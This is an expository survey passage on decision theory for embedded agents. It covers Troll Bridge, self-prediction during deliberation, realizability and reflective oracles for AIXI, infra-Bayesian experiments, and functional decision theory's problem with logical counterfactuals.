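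The case resembles the smoking lesion, with faulty logic in place of the lesion. Crossing would be a symptom of the fault, so the agent avoids crossing, although staying does nothing to repair its logic. An EDT agent can escape the smoking lesion by learning enough about its own desires, but it fails in Troll Bridge because it knows its own program. Demski says in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that theories of the EDT and CDT types only really differ in a case like this: "EDT fails, FDT variants will often succeed." An agent that used counterfactuals could suppose that it crossed without supposing that its logic was inconsistent, and would then expect the bridge to hold. But it would need to know which logical facts to keep fixed when it supposes something logically impossible.

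It is less clear that Eisenstat's original agent makes a mistake. It chooses the risky act only if it can prove that the act pays 10, which would amount to proving that its own logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system like Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So the agent is right to refuse, given how it works. Eisenstat objects to the reason it refuses, because the bad payoff follows logically from the act but isn't really a consequence of it. This objection is stronger against the EDT agent, which assigns probabilities and should be able to weigh a small risk against a gain of 10.

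Another objection is that no real agent is certain of everything provable. A real agent might cross, perhaps many times, before it found the argument, and then stop. It is disputed whether Löb's theorem still applies to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. Using probabilities doesn't by itself block the argument, because the agent at the bridge already reasons with them and the argument works because the agent is certain of what it proves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that probabilistic reasoning removes a different obstacle due to Löb's theorem, which arises when agents must prove that their actions meet some standard.

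Troll Bridge makes the chicken rule hard to keep, but an agent can't simply drop it, because the spurious proofs would return.

### Can you predict what you are deciding?

Long before these programs were written, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that you shouldn't assign probabilities to your own options while choosing between them. Isaac Levi later defended the same view, which he summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". The chicken rule looks like a way to enforce this restriction.

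One argument for the view concerns betting. Rabinowicz summarises it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* before criticising it. If your probabilities are the odds at which you would bet, you have none for your own options. Suppose you like red and white wine equally, and someone offers you a bet that you will order red tonight. You will accept at any odds, because you can order red and collect. Your willingness to bet depends on what you stand to gain and how much you like the wine, so it doesn't reveal a probability. The other argument is that these probabilities would be useless, because they can't help you choose. Levi relies mainly on this second argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, and denies that he or Spohn ever called such probabilities contradictory without making further assumptions.

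In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the arguments for the view one by one and suggests several uses for credences about your own options. You may have had a probability for ordering red wine before you began to deliberate, and he doesn't see why beginning to deliberate should make it irrational to have one. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, goes further and argues that you are free to believe what you want about what you are about to do. On his account, your belief about an immediate act is so closely connected with the act's causes that you can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. If you decide on red, for example, you have excellent evidence that you will order red, even if you have always ordered white before.

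Liu and Price defend Levi's slogan on narrower grounds. When you ask yourself whether you will order red, you normally answer by deciding whether to order it, not by looking for evidence about yourself. They think Joyce and Levi's disagreement is largely about terminology.

If Spohn and Levi are right that a deliberating agent must not assign probabilities to its own acts, such an agent never divides by zero. An EDT agent would then have to treat conditional probabilities as basic, since it couldn't calculate them as ratios. The traveller to Damascus would have no credence about his destination, so no shifts in it could make him keep changing his mind. But an agent that knows its own program and is certain of every logical truth is certain of its act, so it can't obey the ban just by ignoring the question. It has to know less logic or keep itself from learning its choice, and Troll Bridge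 shows how a rule for doing the latter can go wrong. The ban must also cover proofs about the agent's choice, because the agent in the five-and-ten problem has no probabilities.

If Joyce and Hájek are right, you can know what you will do and still choose it rationally. But the five-and-ten agent shows that this knowledge can't be your reason for rejecting the alternatives. The agent's belief that it will take the $5 is true and fully supported by the evidence, and it helps cause the act, but the agent still passes up the larger bill. A defender of self-prediction therefore needs a way to value the $10 that doesn't depend on knowing that the agent will leave it. CDT has the right kind of approach, since it evaluates taking the $10 by what doing so would cause, but if the agent is a program that returns 5, it is logically impossible for that program to take the $10.

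## A model too small to contain its maker

The agent in the five-and-ten problem knows all of its world's source code and still takes the smaller bill. An embedded agent will rarely know that much, because it is smaller than its world and an exact model of that world would have to include an exact model of the agent itself. Newcomb's problem hides this difficulty by stipulating what the predictor does and how often she is right. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about how to use this information, but neither side asks how the agent got it. An agent that had to discover it would need a way to learn about a world that may not match any of its hypotheses.

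### What a true hypothesis guarantees

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a prior probability and then shifts probability towards the ones that best predict what it observes. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true world is among those hypotheses, with a prior probability above zero. Game theorists call this assumption a "grain of truth".

Suppose the true hypothesis has prior probability *w*. The agent's forecast is a weighted average over all its hypotheses, so it gives any sequence of observations at least *w* times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. If you score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the agent's total score is at most log(1/*w*) below the true hypothesis's score. If *w* is one in a thousand, the shortfall is at most about 10 bits, however long the agent runs.

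*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on a stronger result that goes back to Blackwell and Dubins (1962). If realizability holds, the agent's forecasts of the entire future almost surely converge to the true probabilities. This holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past, so the world can contain other agents who are still learning.

Some of this still holds without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant compare hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. The bound on the score holds for every expert, right or wrong, so the agent never predicts much worse than the best of them. But its probabilities may be badly calibrated, its causal model may be wrong, and its beliefs may never settle.

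Suppose you consider only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads three times in four and that it lands tails three times in four. In fact, the coin is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of the heads-heavy hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. When heads are five ahead, the odds are 243 to 1. Tails will eventually pull just as far ahead, and you will become nearly certain of the opposite. You will keep swinging between the two hypotheses for as long as you keep tossing.

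These failures matter to both sides of the Newcomb dispute, since CDT relies on the agent's beliefs about causes and EDT relies on her conditional probabilities.

### Two agents that leave each other out

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has a very large set of hypotheses, which includes every computable environment. It gives each environment the probability that a program written by tossing coins would produce it, which favours simple environments, and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. Even so, Demski and Garrabrant point out that all existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume realizability.

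AIXI can't satisfy that assumption if its world contains another AIXI, because such a world is not among its hypotheses. Strictly, its hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the right value. A program can approximate AIXI's forecasts this way, but not its choices. Choosing requires comparing the values of two acts, and estimates that might still rise can't always settle which value is higher in finite time.

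So if two AIXI agents play a game, each faces an opponent it has not considered, and neither's forecasts are guaranteed to become accurate. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means that each player gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Two AIXI agents don't meet this condition, so they might never come close to an equilibrium.

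Adding the missing hypothesis to one player's set can leave the other player's set incomplete. If Ann and Bob are Bayesian players and we add Ann's actual policy to Bob's hypotheses, his forecasts change. His best policy may then change too, and Ann may not have considered the new one. If we add it to her hypotheses, her policy may change, and Bob's hypotheses may be incomplete again. They need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for agents who use that set.

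Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders can see your map and want to prove it wrong. Realizability is at worst an unrealistic assumption in most machine learning, but it can be contradictory among agents that predict each other.

Demski and Garrabrant criticize AIXI for explaining rational learning by making the agent much bigger than the world it learns about, when an embedded agent is smaller than its world. They don't object to AIXI being impossible to run.

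### An oracle that randomises

Two programs can't predict each other by simulation, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. Computer scientists often study such questions by imagining an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can. An oracle can normally answer questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult it. Those questions require a stronger oracle, and questions about programs that consult the stronger oracle require one stronger still.

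A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. You give it a program and a number *q*, and it tells you whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than *q*. This seems to allow a paradox. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong, because the program would always output 1.

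The oracle avoids the contradiction by saying yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, which equals the threshold, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer at random. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can do this consistently for all programs at once.

If you give AIXI and its environments access to a reflective oracle, AIXI's choices are no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Its hypotheses can then include worlds with other agents like itself, which restores the grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider this version of AIXI excellent and perhaps underappreciated. One reason is that some reflective oracles are the limit of a computable process, so a program could approximate the agent better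 the longer it ran.

But the agent still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation. It knows everything that follows from its beliefs, whereas an embedded agent faces *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from facts it already has. An embedded agent might know the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe and still be unable to work out tomorrow's weather. It then can't tell how well each hypothesis predicted the weather, which it needs to know for Bayesian learning.

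Realizability also fails in mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior over mathematical claims therefore contains no correct hypothesis. If you update it on one proof after another, its probabilities swing much as they did with the fair coin. Logical inductors are an attempt to do better, but as the five-and-ten problem showed, they aren't guaranteed to learn the value of an act they never take.

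### Predicting your own acts

Ordinary AIXI predicts its percepts given its actions, but it doesn't predict the actions themselves. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct remedy, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence and looks for programs that would generate all of it. When it acts, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action, so it treats its own behaviour as evidence about the world, which makes it a kind of EDT agent.

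People had generally assumed that this design would fail, but nobody had proved it. They suspected it would because joint AIXI's acts are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so realizability fails for half of the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the acts.

In their very simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. Yet for some infinite sequence of acts, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the act, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule for any sequence of acts, because one of its hypotheses contains the rule without predicting the acts.

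Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If you rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns the copying rule and every other deterministic environment in the class, even when an adversary picks the acts. So where joint AIXI failed without rescaling, the missing probability must have gone to the sequence ending, not to a wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works for environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

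They also leave open the more important question of how joint AIXI would do if it chose its own acts. It might never produce the adversary's sequence. If it chose 1 every time, for instance, the whole history would be computable and the usual guarantee would apply. So the paper proves that this way of modelling yourself can go wrong, but not that an agent using it would go wrong.

Meulemans and colleagues also have the agent predict its own acts, but they restore realizability. Their agent's hypotheses are about *universes*, each including the agent and its environment. If the true universe is among them, the agent's forecasts of itself and of everyone else converge to the truth. This assumption is stronger than it is for an ordinary learner, because the agent's prior affects its policy, and its policy is part of the universe. Changing the prior can therefore change the true universe, which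 the prior has to include.

The agent must also give every act some positive probability, which keeps it from dividing by zero. It then chooses by EDT. Meulemans and colleagues set functional decision theory aside, partly because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents who don't know that they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. They play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. At the start, each gives probability α to the other being a copy of itself and 1 − α to the other having a policy drawn independently from the same pool.

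Let β be an agent's current credence that the other is a copy, and let *c* be the chance that an independent player would cooperate this round. A copy does whatever the agent does, so the two acts are worth

cooperate: 2[β + (1 − β)*c*]

defect: 1 + 2(1 − β)*c*

The difference is 2β − 1, so the agent cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose α is 30%. Both agents defect at first. But every round in which they do the same thing is evidence that they are copies, because an independent player might have done something else. If *m* is the probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far, then

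β = α / [α + (1 − α)*m*]

Once *m* falls below 3/7, β passes 50% and both agents cooperate from then on. So defecting together eventually leads them to cooperate. But if a quarter of the pool would defect forever against a defector, *m* never falls below 25%. With α at 10%, β then can't rise above about 31%, so the agents never cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues call both outcomes *subjective embedded equilibria*. Each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games. But learning doesn't determine which one they reach; here, α does. Meulemans and colleagues favour a high α because the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

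Once cooperation is certain, defecting has probability zero, so the agent again has no conditional probability for what would follow. The paper fills the gap with a limit in which both agents cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, as ε shrinks to zero. While ε is above zero, defecting always means that the other agent defects too, so cooperation looks better. But you could instead assign probability ε to cases where only one agent defects. The limit would still be certain cooperation, yet defecting would seem to yield 3. The agents' behaviour is the same in both limits, so the choice between them has to rest on something else. In the version of the equilibrium that doesn't rely on each agent's private beliefs, Meulemans and colleagues make this choice from outside the agents, by specifying a distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows.

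They do show that the grain of truth is attainable. They extend reflective oracles to agents of this kind, and they prove that an alternative exists, the *reflective universal inductor*, which can make predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. These agents are idealised, however, and no computer could calculate their prior exactly. These results show that agents can consistently contain models of one another, but not that an agent can do so while being smaller than its world.

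### Where the model comes from

In a comment on Finnveden's (2019) post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Vanessa Kosoy objects to the assumption that decision theorists can first take a model of the world as given and then ask how to choose. She argues that a kind of model is only meaningful if it comes with a way to learn models of that kind. For example, someone who says that an agent has a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem needs to explain how the agent learned which arrows to draw.

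Learning usually takes repetition, so she considers a repeated Newcomb's problem. She claims that any reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from rewards, will end up taking one box because that brings in the money. Such an agent looks like a CDT agent, but the causal relations it learns differ from those of physics, and it comes to believe that taking one box makes the million appear.

This claim is too strong as stated. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by James Bell and colleagues that, in environments that respond to an agent's policy, agents that learn a value for each act can settle only on ratifiable policies. One-boxing is not ratifiable. Kosoy's claim holds if the predictor foresees the learner's random experiments, but it fails if she foresees only the learner's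 policy, as with Garrabrant's exploring agent. Kosoy's larger point still holds, because what the agent ends up believing depends on how it learns.

XOR blackmail is harder for a learner because the learner's world contains a predictor more complex than the learner. Kosoy's answer is to use *incomplete models*, which describe some things and leave the rest open. Suppose that termites strike in 1% of rounds and cost $1,000,000. One incomplete model specifies only that the risk is 1% whether or not a letter comes and whether or not the agent pays. If that model is true, the agent can hold its average loss to $10,000 a round by refusing to pay. In a rival model, the agent won't have termites if it pays. The agent will never see evidence against this model, because the predictor writes to payers only when their houses are sound. But the rival model doesn't guarantee that a letter will come, so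 it leaves open the possibility of termites in every round, at $1,000,000 each. An agent that chooses by what each model guarantees will follow the 1% model and refuse to pay.

Kosoy admits that this method fails in counterfactual mugging, where the predictor responds to what you would have done if a coin had landed the other way. It is unclear how anyone could learn from experience that the predictor does this. An agent that could commit to a choice in advance could test it, but Kosoy isn't convinced that a good agent has to handle the case.

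Abram Demski agrees that decision theory and learning belong together, but he doesn't think repetition settles Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor learns from your past choices and you care much less about later rounds than about this one. You might then take both boxes now and accept an empty box later. Kosoy replies that this is right for an agent with those preferences. Demski answers that the predictor may have worked out your choice before the first round by reasoning about similar cases. A one-boxer would then do better even in that round, so impatience can't justify taking both boxes. He adds that in the last Newcomb's problem you expect to face, there are no future rounds to make one-boxing worthwhile.

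Kosoy's argument is a good reason to distrust a decision theory that needs a model nobody could learn. But it doesn't replace the original dispute, because people still disagree about the final round.

### Judging by the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped create, formalizes incomplete models. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. A hypothesis can therefore be true of the world while leaving most of it unspecified. The agent values each policy at its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set, and picks the policy with the highest value.

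To make this work over time, the theory attaches two extra numbers to each distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*. A policy with return *f* is then worth

λ × (expected value of *f* under μ) + *b*

and the agent uses the lowest such value in the set. The offset matters when the agent learns something. Suppose a fair coin is about to land and your plan earns 4 on heads and 10 on tails, for an average of 7. The coin lands heads. A Bayesian drops the tails branch and values the plan at 4. An infra-Bayesian cuts the scale to 0.5 and puts the lost branch's contribution, 0.5 × 10, into the offset, so the plan is still worth 0.5 × 4 + 5 = 7. (A final rescaling then puts all values back on a common footing.) With several distributions in the set, this keeps a plan that looked best in advance from looking worse merely because one branch has dropped out.

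Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind and tried it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent takes one box with probability *p*. The predictor reads that probability and, with accuracy *a*, predicts one box with probability *p*(2*a* − 1) + 1 − *a*. The expected reward is therefore

*p*(20*a* − 11) + 11 − 10*a*

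This rises with *p* when *a* is above 0.55, so the agent should always take one box above that threshold and both boxes below it. The agent did this across 1,000 simulated episodes at each accuracy.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent, unlike an EDT agent, gets the right answer for the right reason. The experiment can't support that claim. They gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty to guard against. It took one box because the formula it maximised already made the prediction depend on its policy. Any agent that maximised that formula would also have taken one box, and a two-boxer would reject the formula.

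The other experiments tested the worst-case rule on two-armed slot machines. When the set contained only one distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should. In the next test, one arm paid out with a probability between 30% and 70% and the other with a probability between 40% and 80%, and the probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, whose minimum was higher. A Bayesian agent might pull either arm, depending on its prior, although Aryal and colleagues concede that a uniform prior would also lead it to the second.

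In the last test, one arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agents had to learn which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not. Regret is the expected reward an agent lost by not following the best policy for the true world.

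| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. A Bayesian that explored more, by acting on hypotheses drawn at random according to its current probabilities, did little better with the wrong prior, at 595.2. But when the world was probably safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made its median regret 99 times that of the Bayesian.

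These are small problems, with a handful of outcomes and no consequences that carry over between rounds, and Aryal and colleagues note that their bounds on regret still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. More importantly, the slot machines don't test what happens when the truth is missing from an agent's hypotheses, as it is for an embedded agent. Even the Bayesian agent that did so badly in the last test had the true world among its hypotheses, but gave it too low a probability.

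## Dependence without causation

An agent with an accurate model of its world still has to decide which parts of that world depend on its choice. A CDT agent counts only what the choice causes. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) also counts some things the choice doesn't cause, but nobody has yet worked out exactly which ones.

### Two copies

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their paper with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin. Each must cooperate or defect. They sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way.

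| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs match Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, and David Lewis argued that the two are the same problem. A CDT agent reasons that she can't affect her twin's choice and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and leave with $1,000 each. An EDT agent cooperates, because cooperating is evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

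The EDT agent doesn't need a perfect twin to cooperate. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so the threshold is the same too, and she cooperates if the other player's choice is more than 50.05% likely to match hers, whichever way she chooses. More generally, let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates if she does, and *b* the probability if she defects. The EDT agent cooperates whenever *a* is more than 0.001 higher than *b*. She could therefore cooperate with a stranger she is nearly sure will defect, as long as the stranger is a little more likely to cooperate if she does.

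An FDT agent also cooperates with a perfect twin. But if all she knows about a stranger is that their choices match 51% of the time, she can't decide until she knows why they match.

### Why two things match

Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the buyer in Paris had picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking and cancer are correlated because the lesion causes both, but giving up smoking would not remove the lesion. FDT and CDT agents hold the Tokyo calculator's color fixed when they imagine changing the color of the Paris one, and they hold the lesion fixed when they imagine not smoking.

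Two calculators show the same answer to the same sum because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this agreement doesn't require a shared cause. Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events, but a working calculator built by humans would also agree with one built on the opposite side of the universe by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently.

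When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies a calculator's answer to a sum, her note subjunctively depends on the sum, because she would have written something else if the sum had been different.

### The formula and its impossible step

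In the scenarios that an FDT agent imagines, according to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, all instances of her decision function change together. Yudkowsky and Soares write her rule in nearly the same way as a CDT agent's:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(Act = *a*), *x*]

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)]

E[V | …] is the expected value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed, P is her set of beliefs, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone. A CDT agent applies it to her physical act. An FDT agent applies it to a variable that stands for the output of FDT, given her beliefs, her graph and her observations. (The graph contains a variable whose name refers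 to the graph, but this is harmless, because she doesn't need to know the variable's value in order to use it.)

In the twin dilemma, arrows run from this variable to both players' acts. The agent sets it to "cooperate" because both players then cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she set it to "defect", both would defect and she would get $1,000.

The calculation for defecting is the problem. If FDT returns "cooperate" here, then "FDT returns 'defect' here" is mathematically false, just as "6288 + 1048 = 7337" is. To reject defection, the agent therefore needs a logical counterfactual, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem did.

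Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that could describe the world as it would be if any given logical sentence were true. It could be used to calculate, for example, how likely one famous conjecture about prime numbers would be if another were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so their formula requires someone to supply the graph. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to infer logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

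### What would follow from a falsehood

The usual accounts of counterfactuals don't explain dependence without causation. Causalists usually judge "if A were true, B would be true" by whether B is true in the nearest possible worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional counts as true whatever B is. So if it is impossible for you to defect, it is true that if you defected your twin would defect, and also true that if you defected she would cooperate.

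The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals also covers three newer kinds of account, and each has the same trouble:

- Premise semantics combines A with as many actual facts as are consistent with it. No fact is consistent with a contradiction.
- Analyses in terms of conditional probability ask how likely B is given A. If A has probability zero, this means dividing by zero.
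- Causal models use a graph like Pearl's, so they only return whatever arrows somebody has already drawn.

Mathematicians seem to suppose impossible things, as when they prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one. But Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that they then accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they would conclude that if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and also that it would contain a million dollars.

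Nevertheless, some conditionals of this kind seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of Internet encryption, which depends on the unproved assumption that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. If the assumption were false, the encryption would fail. This seems right even if you imagine that someone has proved the assumption. But formal logic alone gives no reason to prefer this claim to the claim that the encryption would still work.

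Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a mathematician doesn't yet know whether the conjecture is false, while an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem is, by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, almost certain that she will take one box and must ask what would happen if she took two. They also say that she needs only a small part of a general theory, enough to work out how a prediction would change if her choice did. This is more persuasive, but that part has yet to be written. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that FDT's proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

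Schwarz raises two further worries about what else should change when an agent supposes that FDT returns a different output. First, she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that FDT doesn't return that output. She is then certain of some claims without being certain of what they imply, so her degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. Second, it is unclear whether she may hold FDT's outputs in other problems fixed when she supposes a different output in this one. If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of some other act in some other problem.

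The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar complaint about the calculators in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). When he imagines the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines one with radically different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms, which doesn't help in deciding how many boxes to take.

### Graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to make these suppositions precise. They state both for updateless decision theory (UDT), but this doesn't matter here because the agent observes nothing before she chooses.

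One way to represent dependence without causation is to draw a graph with a separate node for each algorithm, so that changing the agent's node changes everything connected to it. Drawing this graph requires recognising the agent's algorithm wherever it occurs, even if someone has rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. The graph must also include imperfect correlations. Suppose that the other player does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. The agent should cooperate, because 80% is well above the 50.05% threshold at which cooperating has the higher expected payoff. But if the graph has arrows only to exact copies, it has none to this player, so the agent will treat her choice as fixed and defect for the extra $1,000.

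Even after locating every algorithm, you would still need to know how a change in one affects the others. This is easy to work out for an algorithm that explicitly copies you 80% of the time. It is much harder for an agent who relies on a rough model of your behavior, or for an algorithm that never refers to yours but tends to agree with it.

The other way is to search for proofs. The algorithm takes a complete description of the world, including the agent, and goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it checks whether any act provably leads there, and it returns the first such act it finds. In the twin dilemma, it starts with $1,001,000, which neither act provably yields, because the twin does whatever the agent does. It then tries $1,000,000, proves that cooperating leads to this outcome, and cooperates. Nobody has to locate the twin in the description or specify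 beforehand that her choice depends on the agent's, because the proof covers both.

The method has this advantage, but like Slepnev's agent, it needs an oracle. It also works poorly when outcomes depend on chance. Against the player who copies you 80% of the time, neither act provably leads to a particular payoff, so the algorithm defaults to whichever act comes first alphabetically.

The algorithm can also give bad answers about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High" would pay 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. Asked which act would be best for this program, the algorithm may output "Med", because it can prove that the program doesn't return "Med", and from this it can prove that if the program returns "Med", the payoff is 3. The algorithm avoids such spurious proofs about its own choice, for much the same reason that an agent with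 the chicken rule does. But "High" would clearly have been best for the other program, so the proofs evidently don't capture what people mean by "would".

### Supposing a different agent

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. You could instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who defects, which is a contingent claim, since such agents are possible. They may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that should matter.

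Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of FDT, though not in response to Schwarz, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because a predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function the agent actually uses. To change the prediction, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

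This reply doesn't work well when the predictor studied the agent in person. If she had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have studied that kind of agent instead, and nothing about that is impossible. The reply works better in the twin dilemma. Supposing that the agent is a defector doesn't imply that her twin in the next room is one too, unless we trace her character back to something that shaped them both. If her twin is an alien who came to reason as she does independently, they have no such influence in common.

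Schwarz uses a case called Procreation to show a problem with changing the function's output everywhere at once. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you value being alive, even miserably. You also have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist. FDT therefore recommends having them, and you are miserable. If you supposed only that you were disposed not to have children, your father's choice would stay the same. A defender of FDT can't easily drop this result and keep cooperation with the alien, because both depend on supposing that the output changes everywhere.

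Jessica Taylor also wants to avoid impossible worlds. In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Taylor describes a robot that learns its source code is program A and then does X. It later runs A and finds that A returns X. If the robot still believes it could have done Y, it seems to need a world in which A returns Y, but there is no such world.

One of her alternatives is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before choosing, the robot didn't know what it would do, so it could reason with conditionals such as "if I do Y, I will get $5". Once it knows that it did X, all its conditionals about Y are vacuously true, because it didn't do Y. This view is close to the proof-based approach and shares its problem with spurious proofs. Taylor adds that the view makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice,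 because an agent who can already work out what the other will do has no use for those conditionals.

She came to prefer *policy-dependent source code*. On this view, if the robot had done Y after reading its code, its code would have been different, say program B, and it would have read B instead of A. This supposition isn't contradictory, but it changes the past, because the robot's programmers must have written a different program. It also makes what the robot sees now depend on what it would do later.

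A commenter objected that a world with different code might also differ in other ways. Suppose a robot has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, and going left has always paid $10. It asks what would happen if it went right. A robot that goes right despite that experience might be most likely to exist in a strange world where going right pays $100. If our robot imagines that world, it will go right too, and get $5. Taylor granted that such worlds may be strange in problematic ways, but thought it even stranger to imagine a perfect maximiser for which going right is best. She compared the objection to the smoking lesion problem. The comparison seems correct but not very reassuring, because the robot would be choosing an act based on the kind of robot that performs it.

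Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* suggests that if what you know leaves only one act possible, you erase some of that information until at least two are possible, and then compare consistent worlds. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, if you can see the million, you know that you will take only one box, so there is nothing left to decide. Leong would have you forget what you see and what you are going to do. You then compare a possible agent who sees a full box, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000 with one who sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000, and you prefer to be the first. In the five-and-ten problem, you forget that you are a maximiser, and taking the $10 then correctly looks better.

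You can also forget too much. In another of Leong's examples, people who take one box can then choose between $1,000 and $2,000 more, while people who take both can choose between nothing and $10,000,000 more. If you remember that you always take the larger sum, two-boxing gets you $10,001,000 and one-boxing gets you $1,002,000. If you forget this, two-boxing might leave you with only $1,000. Leong's solution is to compare plans that cover all the choices at once.

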